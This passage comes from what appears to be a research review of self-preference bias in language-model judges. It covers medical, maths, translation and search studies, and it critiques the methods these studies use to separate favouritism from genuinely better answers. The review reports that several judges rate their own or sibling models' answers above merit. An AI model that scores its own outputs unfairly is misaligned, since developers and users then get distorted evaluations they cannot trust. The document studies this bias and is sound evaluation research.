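| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1. The effect was much clearer on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's ratio there was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. When a judge seldom passes other models' faulty code, even a modest number of false passes for its own code produces a large ratio.

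Some of this apparent favouritism may be repeated error, as with wrong answer keys. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may write faulty code and then, when judging, mark it correct. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own answers, so recognition may still contribute.

On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than the panel of judges did. The panel included a model from each family, so the study probably underestimates the bias. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. Negative criteria, which describe something an answer should not do, were also more vulnerable. Safety tests may be vulnerable too, because they often depend on negative criteria, such as whether an answer gives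 dangerous instructions. However, HealthBench measures the quality of medical advice, not refusals.

Rubrics produced much less self-preference than pairwise judging, but about as much as asking the judge for a single numerical score.

### Sibling models

Replacing the judge with another model from the same developer may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges from four families of openly available models favoured answers from their own family. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders for 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own answers.

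To measure a judge's bias towards its own family of models, the researchers compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. Support is the average share of a win that a judge gave to a family, with a tie counting as half a win. Comparing one judge's support for different families would mix bias with answer quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study, so even a fair judge would support them more than the others. By that measure, Qwen's judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the judge from Yi, the weakest family, had none.

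| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The differences, calculated from unrounded figures, average 6.7 points. If the two orders produced different winners, the researchers counted a tie. This happened in 55.4% of cases and probably reduced the measured family preference. Adding blind human verdicts to the analysis did not weaken the effect, though the two human graders agreed on only two-thirds of the answers.

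The study also provides newer evidence on familiarity. Judges' average token probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from their own family and 4 for answers from other families (lower perplexity means more predictable text). When the researchers controlled for this difference, the estimated family effect fell by 61% but remained statistically significant. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share that familiarity causes, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. The models are also fairly old, and none is from a closed developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

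### Medical answers

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues used much newer judges, with two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked the eight anonymous answers to every question, in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

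Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the author placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model does not appear to favour itself merely because it writes good answers.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, with an average bias of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 2.22. Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked best overall, had a bias of 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers ranked lowest, had the smallest bias, at 0.32. In simulated patient consultations, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

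The grading criteria do not seem to have caused the bias. When the judges ranked answers to a sample of 100 questions on overall quality alone, the bias was still 1.26 places. Scores and ranks could also indicate opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Terra presumably marked all answers strictly, so its low scores for itself hid its preference.

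This is a far stronger blind preference than Chae and colleagues or Żatuchin found. The models in the story experiment chose the content but wrote no prose, while those describing products and films wrote prose from the same facts. The medical models chose both the content and the wording, so a judge could favour an answer because it gives the advice the judge would have given. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and measures.

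Medical judges also favoured their family's answers, by an average of 1.27 places, but this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't separately measure favouritism towards sibling models. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is still possible that some judges ranked their own answers higher because those answers were better than the other judges realised.

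## Telling favouritism from better answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. Developers usually pick strong models as judges, and a strong model often writes the better answer. A judge that picks its own answer shows *merited self-preference* if that answer is better and *unmerited self-preference* if the other one is.

Even when a model prefers its own worse answer, that doesn't prove favouritism, because a weak judge makes mistakes about everyone's answers. Suppose a model can't solve a maths problem and has to compare its own wrong solution with another model's correct one. If it can't tell which is right, it will pick its own about half the time, but it would pick a third model's wrong solution just as often. To demonstrate favouritism, researchers have to rule out both that the model's answers are better and that it can't tell which answers are right.

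### Questions with a known answer

The simplest way to rule out better answers as the explanation is to use questions that a program can mark. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. The judges received each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

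The researchers then looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two figures for each judge:

merited share = times it picked its own right answer / times it picked its own answer

unmerited rate = times it picked its own wrong answer / times its own answer was the wrong one

The paper calls these the legitimate self-preference ratio and the harmful self-preference propensity. Here are five judges' results on the maths problems, averaged over the seven opponents. The second column covers all pairs, including those where both answers were right or both were wrong.

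| Judge | Picked its own answer | Merited share | Unmerited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

The two figures in the last row don't contradict each other, because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is the right one in 190 pairs and the wrong one in 10, and the judge picks it in 180 of the 190 and 9 of the 10. Its merited share is 180 out of 189, or 95%, because its own answer is usually right. Its unmerited rate is 9 out of 10, or 90%, because it almost always picks its own answer even when that answer is wrong.

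Across the eleven judges, models that did better on the tasks picked their own answers more often, and more of those choices were merited. They were also more accurate judges overall, with a correlation between task performance and judging accuracy of 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the task. But the unmerited rate also tended to rise with ability, clearly in maths and factual knowledge and only weakly in programming. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception in maths.

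The 86.2% figure for Qwen 2.5 72B is less reliable than it appears. As judge, Qwen picked its own wrong answer about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, and every time against the other five opponents. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so those five results are probably based on very few problems, yet each counts as much in the average as the result for GPT-4o.

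This method assumes that correctness alone determines which answer is better, which is reasonable for a maths problem. It rules out the possibility that the judges preferred an answer because it was better, but not that they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, because they never compared another model's wrong answer with the same right answer.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* adds that comparison. It starts with the cases in which the judge's answer was wrong, or was the worse of the two. The researchers replaced this answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same opponent, and had the judge compare again:

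surplus = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

The opponent's answer is the same in both comparisons. If several other models had also lost on that question, the researchers averaged over them. A judge that errs only because the question is hard should have a surplus of about zero, because the question is equally hard for it whichever model wrote the losing answer.

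The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, including the one by Chen and colleagues and the 2024 study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues. These are some of the results for maths and factual knowledge. The third column is the difference between the second and the fourth.

| Judge and task | Picked its own losing answer | Picked another model's losing answer | Surplus in percentage points |
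|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

Qwen 2.5 72B's rate in maths is 54.1% in the rerun and 86.2% in the original study, probably because the rerun averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. Only 20 problems were usable for this judge.

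In maths, Gemma 2 27B picked its own wrong solutions 42.7% of the time, but it picked other models' wrong solutions nearly as often, so the raw rate alone would overstate its self-preference. The correction also changed which judges looked worst. In programming, Qwen 2.5 72B had one of the lowest raw rates of the eleven judges, at 25.8%, but the largest surplus, at 10.3 points.

The paper summarises its results with two percentages that are easy to misread. The first is that about 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Each finding is for one judge on one dataset. In 28 of the 54 combinations in the results table, the surplus was too large to put down to chance, so these combinations showed self-preference that confusion alone can't explain.

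The second percentage, 89.6%, is the average reduction in measured self-preference from the swap. For Qwen 2.5 72B in maths, self-preference fell from 54.1 to 20.0, a 63% reduction. The remaining 10.4% is the part that exceeds the judges' preference for other models' losing answers. The conference abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* instead describes the 89.6% as the share of all self-preference that the surviving findings cover, and the plain-language summary describes it as the share of reported instances with no sign of favouritism. Neither description fits the results, whereas the reductions in the table do average 89.6% if the four rows on news summaries are left out.

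The remaining 10.4% is also a poor guide to any single judge. When a surplus is negative, the reduction is more than 100%. Llama 3.2 3B's result in factual knowledge, for example, counts as a reduction of 167%. Judges that preferred other models' losing answers therefore raise the average reduction and partly hide those that favoured their own. For a developer who uses Qwen 2.5 72B as a judge, the relevant figure is its 20 points rather than the average.

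The swap is a fair comparison only if the substitute answer is as tempting as the judge's own. Both answers lost to the same opponent, but one may have lost by a wider margin. The researchers found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall success rates. The results also held when substitutes were limited to those that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or to those from models of similar ability. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference.

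The assumption is weakest where there is no answer key. To rerun the study of news summaries, the researchers had GPT-5.2 decide which summary was better, after checking its instructions against a small set of human verdicts. GPT-4's surplus on the two sets of articles was −18 and −23 points, which would mean that it preferred other models' losing summaries to its own. But the substitutes for GPT-4 were newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

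The swap also casts doubt on a popular remedy, having the judge reason in writing before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they did this. Qwen 2.5 7B's unmerited rate in maths fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. In the rerun, however, its surplus over other models' wrong answers rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points when it reasoned first, and that of Qwen 2.5 14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4. Written reasoning may make a judge more accurate without reducing its bias towards its own answers, though the comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning used very different numbers of problems.

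### Comparing the judge's scores with human scores

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality, and the two obvious comparisons both mislead. If a judge scores its own answers higher than other models' answers, they may be better. If it scores its own answers higher than human graders do, it may be lenient with everyone. *Play Favorites* makes both comparisons at once with a regression, an equation whose coefficients a program fits to the data:

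judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ × S + γⱼ × own + λ × family + η + ε

Here S is the average score that three human graders gave the same answer. The other terms are:

- α is a constant, and δⱼ is the general leniency or strictness of judge j.
- βⱼ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones.
- "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it did not, so γⱼ is the judge's self-bias.
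- "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ is the family bias. It is the same for all judges in a family.
- η adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or conciseness, and ε is the remaining error.

The paper illustrates this with a simulated judge that has β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and most of the other terms set to zero. If human graders give an answer 0.5, this judge gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 when the judge wrote it. The 0.25 difference stays the same however good the judge's answers are on average, because S already accounts for their quality.

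For the real data, nine models answered 596 requests and scored all the answers on six qualities. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had negative self-bias, mainly because it marked its own answers down for faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

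These biases are small, but so were the differences between the models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was only about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-bias. A developer who let either model choose between the two could end up with the worse one.

The method depends on the human scores measuring quality well. All three graders agreed on 81% of the scores, but mostly because high scores were common. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If GPT-4o's answers were better in a way the graders missed, the regression would count the difference as self-bias. As a check, the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from one family of judges and removed that family from the rest of the analysis. The same judges still showed positive self-bias.

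The regression also assumes that, apart from self-bias, judges score answers on the same qualities as people do. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, its higher scores for length will look like self-bias. In this dataset, adding a term for length left the estimates almost unchanged.

### Pairs of nearly equal answers

Human scores are expensive, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, replaced them with scores from two models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders, and the researchers calculated

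self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of other models' pairs in which it picks a preselected answer in both orders

The second term is the baseline, which uses pairs of answers that the judge had no part in writing and whose scores are close to that of the judge's own answer. The researchers also tested whether each judge could recognise the better answer in 100 easy pairs, with scores at least 2.5 points apart, because a judge that guesses at random would otherwise look neutral.

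| Judge | Picked its own answer | Baseline | Difference in percentage points | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 | 82% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | 10.0 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

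Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. Judging accurately didn't prevent favouritism. Of the 13 models that were right on at least 80% of the easy pairs, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points. LongCat-Flash-Chat had both the highest accuracy and the largest bias. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either, since DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote some of the best answers and was close to neutral.

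The paired answers may not have been equally good. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on about half the answers, so their average is an imprecise measure for such a narrow band. Three human experts checked deliberately close cases and agreed with the scoring models 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

A more serious weakness is that the baseline corrects for position bias but not for style. Yang and colleagues intended it to remove a judge's general preference for a certain style or length. But their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer preselected once, so any preference for one style cancels out of the baseline. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

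If most judges favour LongCat's writing for qualities that the two scoring models don't measure, LongCat would pick its own answers more often than the baseline even without any bias towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result could have the opposite cause. To check for this, researchers would need to see how other judges decide the same pairs, much as Awuni and colleagues did to measure family preference.

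Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the judges that favoured themselves. They had each judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as its verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Having the judges write out their reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased self-preference slightly, which is consistent with the doubts raised by the swap test.

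### What remains after the corrections

These methods show that a raw count of how often a judge picks its own answer is close to useless as a measure of favouritism. Most of the preference disappears after allowing for better answers and general confusion. But some judges still clearly favour their own answers, and on tasks with an answer key, better answers can't explain this. These judges include some of the most capable models in each study. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for self-preference, but the mistakes it does make aren't reliably less biased towards its own answers.

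The direction and size of the bias also vary between judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in the regression, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers in the near-equal pairs. The two studies used different methods, so the developer's later training may or may not explain the difference. Either way, a developer can't assume that a new judge has the same bias as the model it replaces.

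### When one of the answers is a refusal

All these methods need a way to decide whether one answer is better or both are equally good. When one answer is a refusal, that depends on whether refusing was right. A written policy can settle clear cases, such as the request for fake café reviews. For borderline requests, such as a question about medicine doses that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger, reasonable people will disagree about the correct answer.

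None of the four studies examined this problem. *Play Favorites* left out potentially harmful requests. Its instructions for scoring completeness tell the judge to rate an evasive answer as complete "if appropriate", so the judge must decide whether the refusal was justified. An additional analysis used older data in which people had also rated harmlessness, but reports only each judge's overall self-bias.

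A judge's view of refusals could easily show up in the regression as self-bias. Suppose a judge scores every refusal 0.3 higher than human graders do, whoever wrote it, and otherwise agrees with them. Suppose the judge also refuses 40% of a set of borderline requests when it answers them itself, while the other models refuse 10%. Its own answers will then score 0.12 higher than the human scores on average, and the other models' answers 0.03 higher. The regression estimate of self-bias would be roughly 0.09, even though the judge treats its own refusals the same as other models' refusals.

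For a developer who wants to know which model refuses more appropriately, this error is as misleading as favouritism, because it also raises the judge's own score. But the remedy is different, since clearer rules about when to refuse might help and hiding or rewriting the judge's answers would not.

Analysing only pairs scored within 0.25 points of each other would probably leave out the comparisons that matter most, those between a refusal and a full compliant answer. The two scoring models rated relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, but did not score harm separately. A two-sentence refusal would probably score low on depth, so it would rarely come that close to a compliant answer.

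The swap test looks the easiest to adapt. A researcher could collect requests that the judge wrongly refused, replace its refusals with another model's wrong refusals, and see whether the judge's preference changes. If it doesn't, the judge favours refusals in general, not just its own. Someone would still have to decide which refusals were wrong, and the substitutes would have to be similar in length and tone. Otherwise the result could depend on the wording rather than on who wrote it.

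## Writing and marking combined in one model

In a one-model pipeline, self-preference and generator self-bias might add up, overlap or strengthen each other. Researchers were already building such pipelines in 2023, but only later measured the two biases separately.

### Early examiners and interviewers

Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, had GPT-4 write 10,000 questions in 1,000 subject areas and mark the answers of eight other models. They gave it both jobs because, when it marked another model's answers to 100 questions from an existing set, 18 of its verdicts were wrong, mainly, they thought, because of gaps in its knowledge of the subjects. A model that writes its own questions can avoid such gaps. As a check, human experts read GPT-4's own answers to 100 of the questions it had written and found no mistakes.

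GPT-4 would also have an advantage as a target if the questions covered only subjects familiar to it, but it was not one of the eight models tested. Bai and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed that several models take turns as examiner, mark one another's answers and decide the result by vote.

*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses a model, normally GPT-4o, to interview the target model being tested. The interviewer rewrites a question from an existing benchmark so that the target can't rely on a memorised answer. It marks the target's reply, gives a hint if something is wrong and lets the target try again. It then asks follow-up questions and marks those answers too.

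To look for self-preference, the researchers had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B interview themselves and one another. On the rewritten maths questions, GPT-4o and Llama 8B scored themselves slightly lower than the other interviewers scored them. Llama 70B scored itself slightly higher, but this hardly affected the ranking. On the follow-up questions in maths, Llama 70B again gave itself higher scores, but it did the same for the other models. The researchers could not tell whether it marked leniently or asked easier questions.

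Suppose that targets pass 75 of 100 follow-up questions with one interviewer and 85 of 100 with another. The second interviewer may have asked easier questions, so that the targets got ten more right, or it may have asked equally hard questions and passed ten wrong answers. The scores would be the same in both cases. A third model could mark both sets of answers to show which had happened, since the gap would remain only if the second interviewer's questions were easier.

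Hints also make the scores harder to interpret. With GPT-4o as interviewer, Llama 3.1 70B got 25.4% of the maths questions right at the first attempt and 55.2% by the third. A model whose hints happen to suit its own way of working could gain a large advantage when it interviews itself, even without asking easy questions or marking leniently.

### One role at a time, then both

*Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested writing and marking separately before combining them. The three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, translated from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. The researchers chose languages with relatively little training data because the leading models rate one another's translations between major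 languages as almost perfect, which leaves few differences to measure.

There were three conditions, each with 200 source texts per language direction:

| Condition | Who wrote the source texts | Who scored the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Test writing only | One of the three models | MetricX, a separate model trained to rate translations |
| Judging only | People, for the public FLORES-200 test set | One of the three models |
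| Both roles | One of the three models | The same model |

The generator wrote each source text to a given topic, style and length. A judge saw the source text and a translation, and scored the translation from 1 to 6. The generator normally also wrote a reference translation, but no scorer used it, so wrong answer keys, the largest source of bias in *Silencer*, could not bias the scores.

The researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. The bias of a model M is then

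bias(M) = M's average rank when M holds the role − M's average rank when the other models hold it

A negative number means that M ranks itself better than its peers rank it. These are the average ranks for translations from Bemba when each model held both roles:

| Translator | Gemini writes and judges | GPT writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
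| GPT | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Gemini's bias is 1.00 − (1.52 + 1.70) / 2 = −0.61, close to the −0.591 in the paper's main results. Each model ranked itself first, and its confidence interval doesn't overlap with those of the other two translators.

The main results for all four languages are as follows:

| Source language | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | −0.591 | −0.202 | −0.617 |
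| Aymara | −0.157 | −0.315 | −0.617 |
| Luo | −0.300 | −0.508 | −0.540 |
| Kurdish | 0.005 | −0.150 | −0.425 |
| Average | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Eleven of the twelve figures are negative. The exception is Gemini on Kurdish, where its assessment of its own translations matched the average assessment by the other models. Gemini's bias varied widely between languages, so a figure for one language does not reliably predict the figure for another.

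### Do the two biases compound?

Xu and colleagues describe the two sources of bias as additive, but also write that combining them amplifies the bias and can have a compounding effect. These claims are not the same. If the biases are additive, the total should equal the sum of the parts, and if they compound in the usual sense, it should be larger. The averages for translation into English allow a rough comparison:

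| Condition | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Sum of the two | −0.426 | −0.682 | −0.396 |
| Both roles | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models showed more bias when they both wrote the test and judged the answers than when they only wrote the test. The paper bases its remark about compounding on this comparison, which is weak evidence because adding a biased judge to a biased test would increase the bias even if the two biases partly overlapped. The combined bias was 61% of the sum of the two separate biases for Gemini, 43% for GPT and 139% for Claude, so only Claude's result looks like compounding.

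Another table in the paper lists Gemini's test-writing bias as −0.174 instead of −0.124. With that figure, Gemini's combined bias falls even further short of the sum.

Gemini and GPT were also more biased when they only judged than when they did both jobs. The conditions differ in other ways, so this does not show that writing the test made them fairer judges. The judging-only condition used human-written texts, and the revised paper moves those results to an appendix, with a warning that they are not directly comparable with the rest. When the three translations of a text are close in quality, a small preference can change their order, and human-written texts may produce more or fewer such cases.

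The scoring also differs. MetricX gives finer scores than a six-point scale, so it should produce fewer ties, which affects the average ranks. There is also a limit to how much self-bias can improve a model's rank. With both roles on Bemba, Gemini already had an average rank of 1.00 from its own judging, so more bias could not improve it.

To find out whether the biases compound, researchers would need to have M and another judge each mark both a test M wrote and a test someone else wrote, with all other conditions equal. The biases compound if writing the test gives M a larger advantage when M is also the judge.

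### The same question in search

Research on search engines comes closer to this design. Rahmani and colleagues used 82 queries, of which people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18 and T5, an older model, wrote 13. People and GPT-4 had both labelled how relevant the search results were. For each judge, the researchers could therefore estimate how much higher search systems scored on GPT-4's queries than on the others, after adjusting for features such as query length and difficulty.

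| Measure | Extra score on GPT-4's queries, human labels | Extra score on GPT-4's queries, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| NDCG | 0.059 | 0.019 |

MAP and NDCG both run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system places relevant results near the top, but NDCG also accounts for how relevant each result is. Giving GPT-4 both roles nearly doubled the extra score on MAP but cut it by about two-thirds on NDCG. Both changes were barely statistically significant and are based on 18 queries.

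They also concern the scores of all search systems together. The regression had no term for whether GPT-based systems gained more than others when GPT-4 both wrote the test cases and judged the answers, which would be needed to measure self-bias. For judging alone, it estimated that GPT-4's labels gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.032 on MAP and no clear advantage on NDCG.

Two earlier studies of machine-written search tests found even less evidence of this bias. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found no clear sign that GPT-4's queries favoured systems that used GPT-4, although every type of system scored higher on machine-written queries than on real ones. In *SynDL* (2024), GPT-based systems did not rank higher when GPT-4 supplied the relevance labels. Rahmani and colleagues likewise conclude that machine-written tests distort absolute scores more than they distort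 comparisons between systems.

Search may be an unusually mild case, because the systems in these studies return existing passages and the judge reads nothing that its own model wrote. In translation, by contrast, the model being tested writes every answer.

### Biased peers as the standard

Xu and colleagues had no human ratings, so they treated the other two models' average rank as the true one. This makes each result depend heavily on which models are the peers. In the Bemba ranks, GPT ranked its own translations at 1.18 and Gemini ranked them at 1.21. GPT's bias comes almost entirely from Claude, which ranked them at 1.54. GPT's bias would be −0.03 with Gemini as the only peer and −0.36 with Claude as the only peer.

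A more serious problem is that the peers favour themselves, and each peer that ranks itself first pushes the other models down. Suppose all three models translate equally well and Gemini is a perfectly fair judge, so it gives every translation the same score and therefore rank 1. GPT and Claude each rank themselves first and the other two joint second.

| Translator | Gemini judges | GPT judges | Claude judges | Bias |
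|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1.0 |
| GPT | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Claude | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

By the formula, the only fair judge is the most biased of the three.

The example assumes that tied translations share the better rank, and the published figures suggest that they do. If tied translations instead received the average of the ranks they occupy, the three average ranks from any judge would add up to 6. In the Bemba results, they add up to 3.85 with Gemini as judge, 4.63 with GPT and 4.41 with Claude. A judge that awards more ties therefore gives better ranks to all three models, including itself.

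One way to correct for this is to subtract each judge's overall average from the ranks it gave. In the invented example, the fair judge's bias then shrinks to −0.33, while the other two have −0.83. The order is now right, but the fair judge's bias is still not zero because its peers push it down. With the same correction, the real biases on Bemba become −0.39 for Gemini, −0.36 for GPT and −0.67 for Claude. All three models still favour themselves, but GPT's bias nearly doubles and Gemini's falls by more than a third. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the differences between models.

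### Repetitive source texts

One possible reason a model translates its own texts better than other models' texts is that it avoids anything it can't translate when it writes a text and a reference translation together. Gemini's Bemba results are good evidence for this. When Gemini wrote only the texts, the translations averaged −8.49 on MetricX, where 0 is best. When it also wrote the reference translations, the average was −2.73. The change was much smaller for GPT and Claude.

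Leaving out the reference translation did not remove the bias. When each model wrote only the source texts and also judged the translations, the biases ranged from −0.253 to −0.763 on Bemba and from −0.293 to −0.488 on Aymara, about as large on average as with reference translations.

Xu and colleagues propose that a model with a limited command of a language keeps writing the same kind of text in it, a sort of private dialect that it also finds easy to translate. To measure this, they used chrF, which scores the overlap between two texts in short sequences of characters. The calculation has three steps:

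1. Take one text by model A and compute its chrF with every text by model B. If A and B are the same model, leave out the comparison of the text with itself.
2. Keep the five highest scores and average them.
3. Repeat this for all of A's texts and average the results.

Every model's Bemba and Aymara texts resembled its own other texts more than they resembled texts by the other models, even though the prompts varied the topic. Subtracting the average similarity to the other two models' texts from the similarity to the model's own texts gives these differences:

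| Language of the source texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Bemba | 3.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| English, for translation into Bemba | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

GPT has the most distinctive texts and Claude the least, and their test-writing biases follow the same order. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the proposed cause fits the test-writing results. It doesn't fit the results when one model both writes the tests and judges the answers, where Claude had by far the largest bias. Most of that bias probably comes from Claude's judging, or from some interaction between the roles that repetition doesn't explain.

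Some of the texts were so repetitive that they were broken. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's, a sequence of four words recurred at least ten times, while Claude produced no such texts. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times. Gemini's translation of it omits the repetition and ends with a sensible sentence about "various other activities".

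The researchers suggest that models are better at repairing their own broken texts, but the evidence is slight. Gemini repaired 12 of its own 89 broken texts, while GPT repaired 8 of them and Claude 5 (counts calculated from the paper's percentages). On GPT's 23 broken texts, GPT and Gemini each repaired four and Claude repaired five, so GPT had no advantage on its own texts.

A filter provides a better test of the proposed cause. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers selected the 50 that were most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 that were least similar, and 50 at random. If repetition causes the bias, the least similar texts should have the least. These are the biases with both roles, averaged over Aymara and Bemba:

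| Texts used | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| 50 at random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| 50 least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The difference between the most and least similar texts is statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT. For a developer considering the filter, the random texts are a more useful comparison because they represent an unfiltered test. Compared with those texts, the filter removed about a quarter of Gemini's bias, almost none of Claude's and none of GPT's. Repetition therefore seems to be a minor cause of the bias, at least for two of the three models. More varied test cases are worth having for other reasons, but they won't make a one-model pipeline fair.

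### Tests written in English

The bias was much weaker when the models wrote the source texts in English. With both roles, the results were:

| Direction | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Bemba | −0.145 | 0.103 | 0.138 |
| English to Aymara | 0.016 | −0.092 | 0.069 |

Four of the six figures are positive, which means the model ranked itself slightly worse than its peers did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' command of English. All three write varied English, so none has a very distinctive style.

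That can't be the whole explanation, because the judging bias was also smaller for translation out of English when people wrote the source texts. On those texts, the average judging bias was −0.302 for Gemini, −0.443 for GPT and −0.303 for Claude when they translated into English, and −0.110, 0.049 and 0.099 when they translated out of English. The models didn't write these source texts, so writing them can't have caused the difference.

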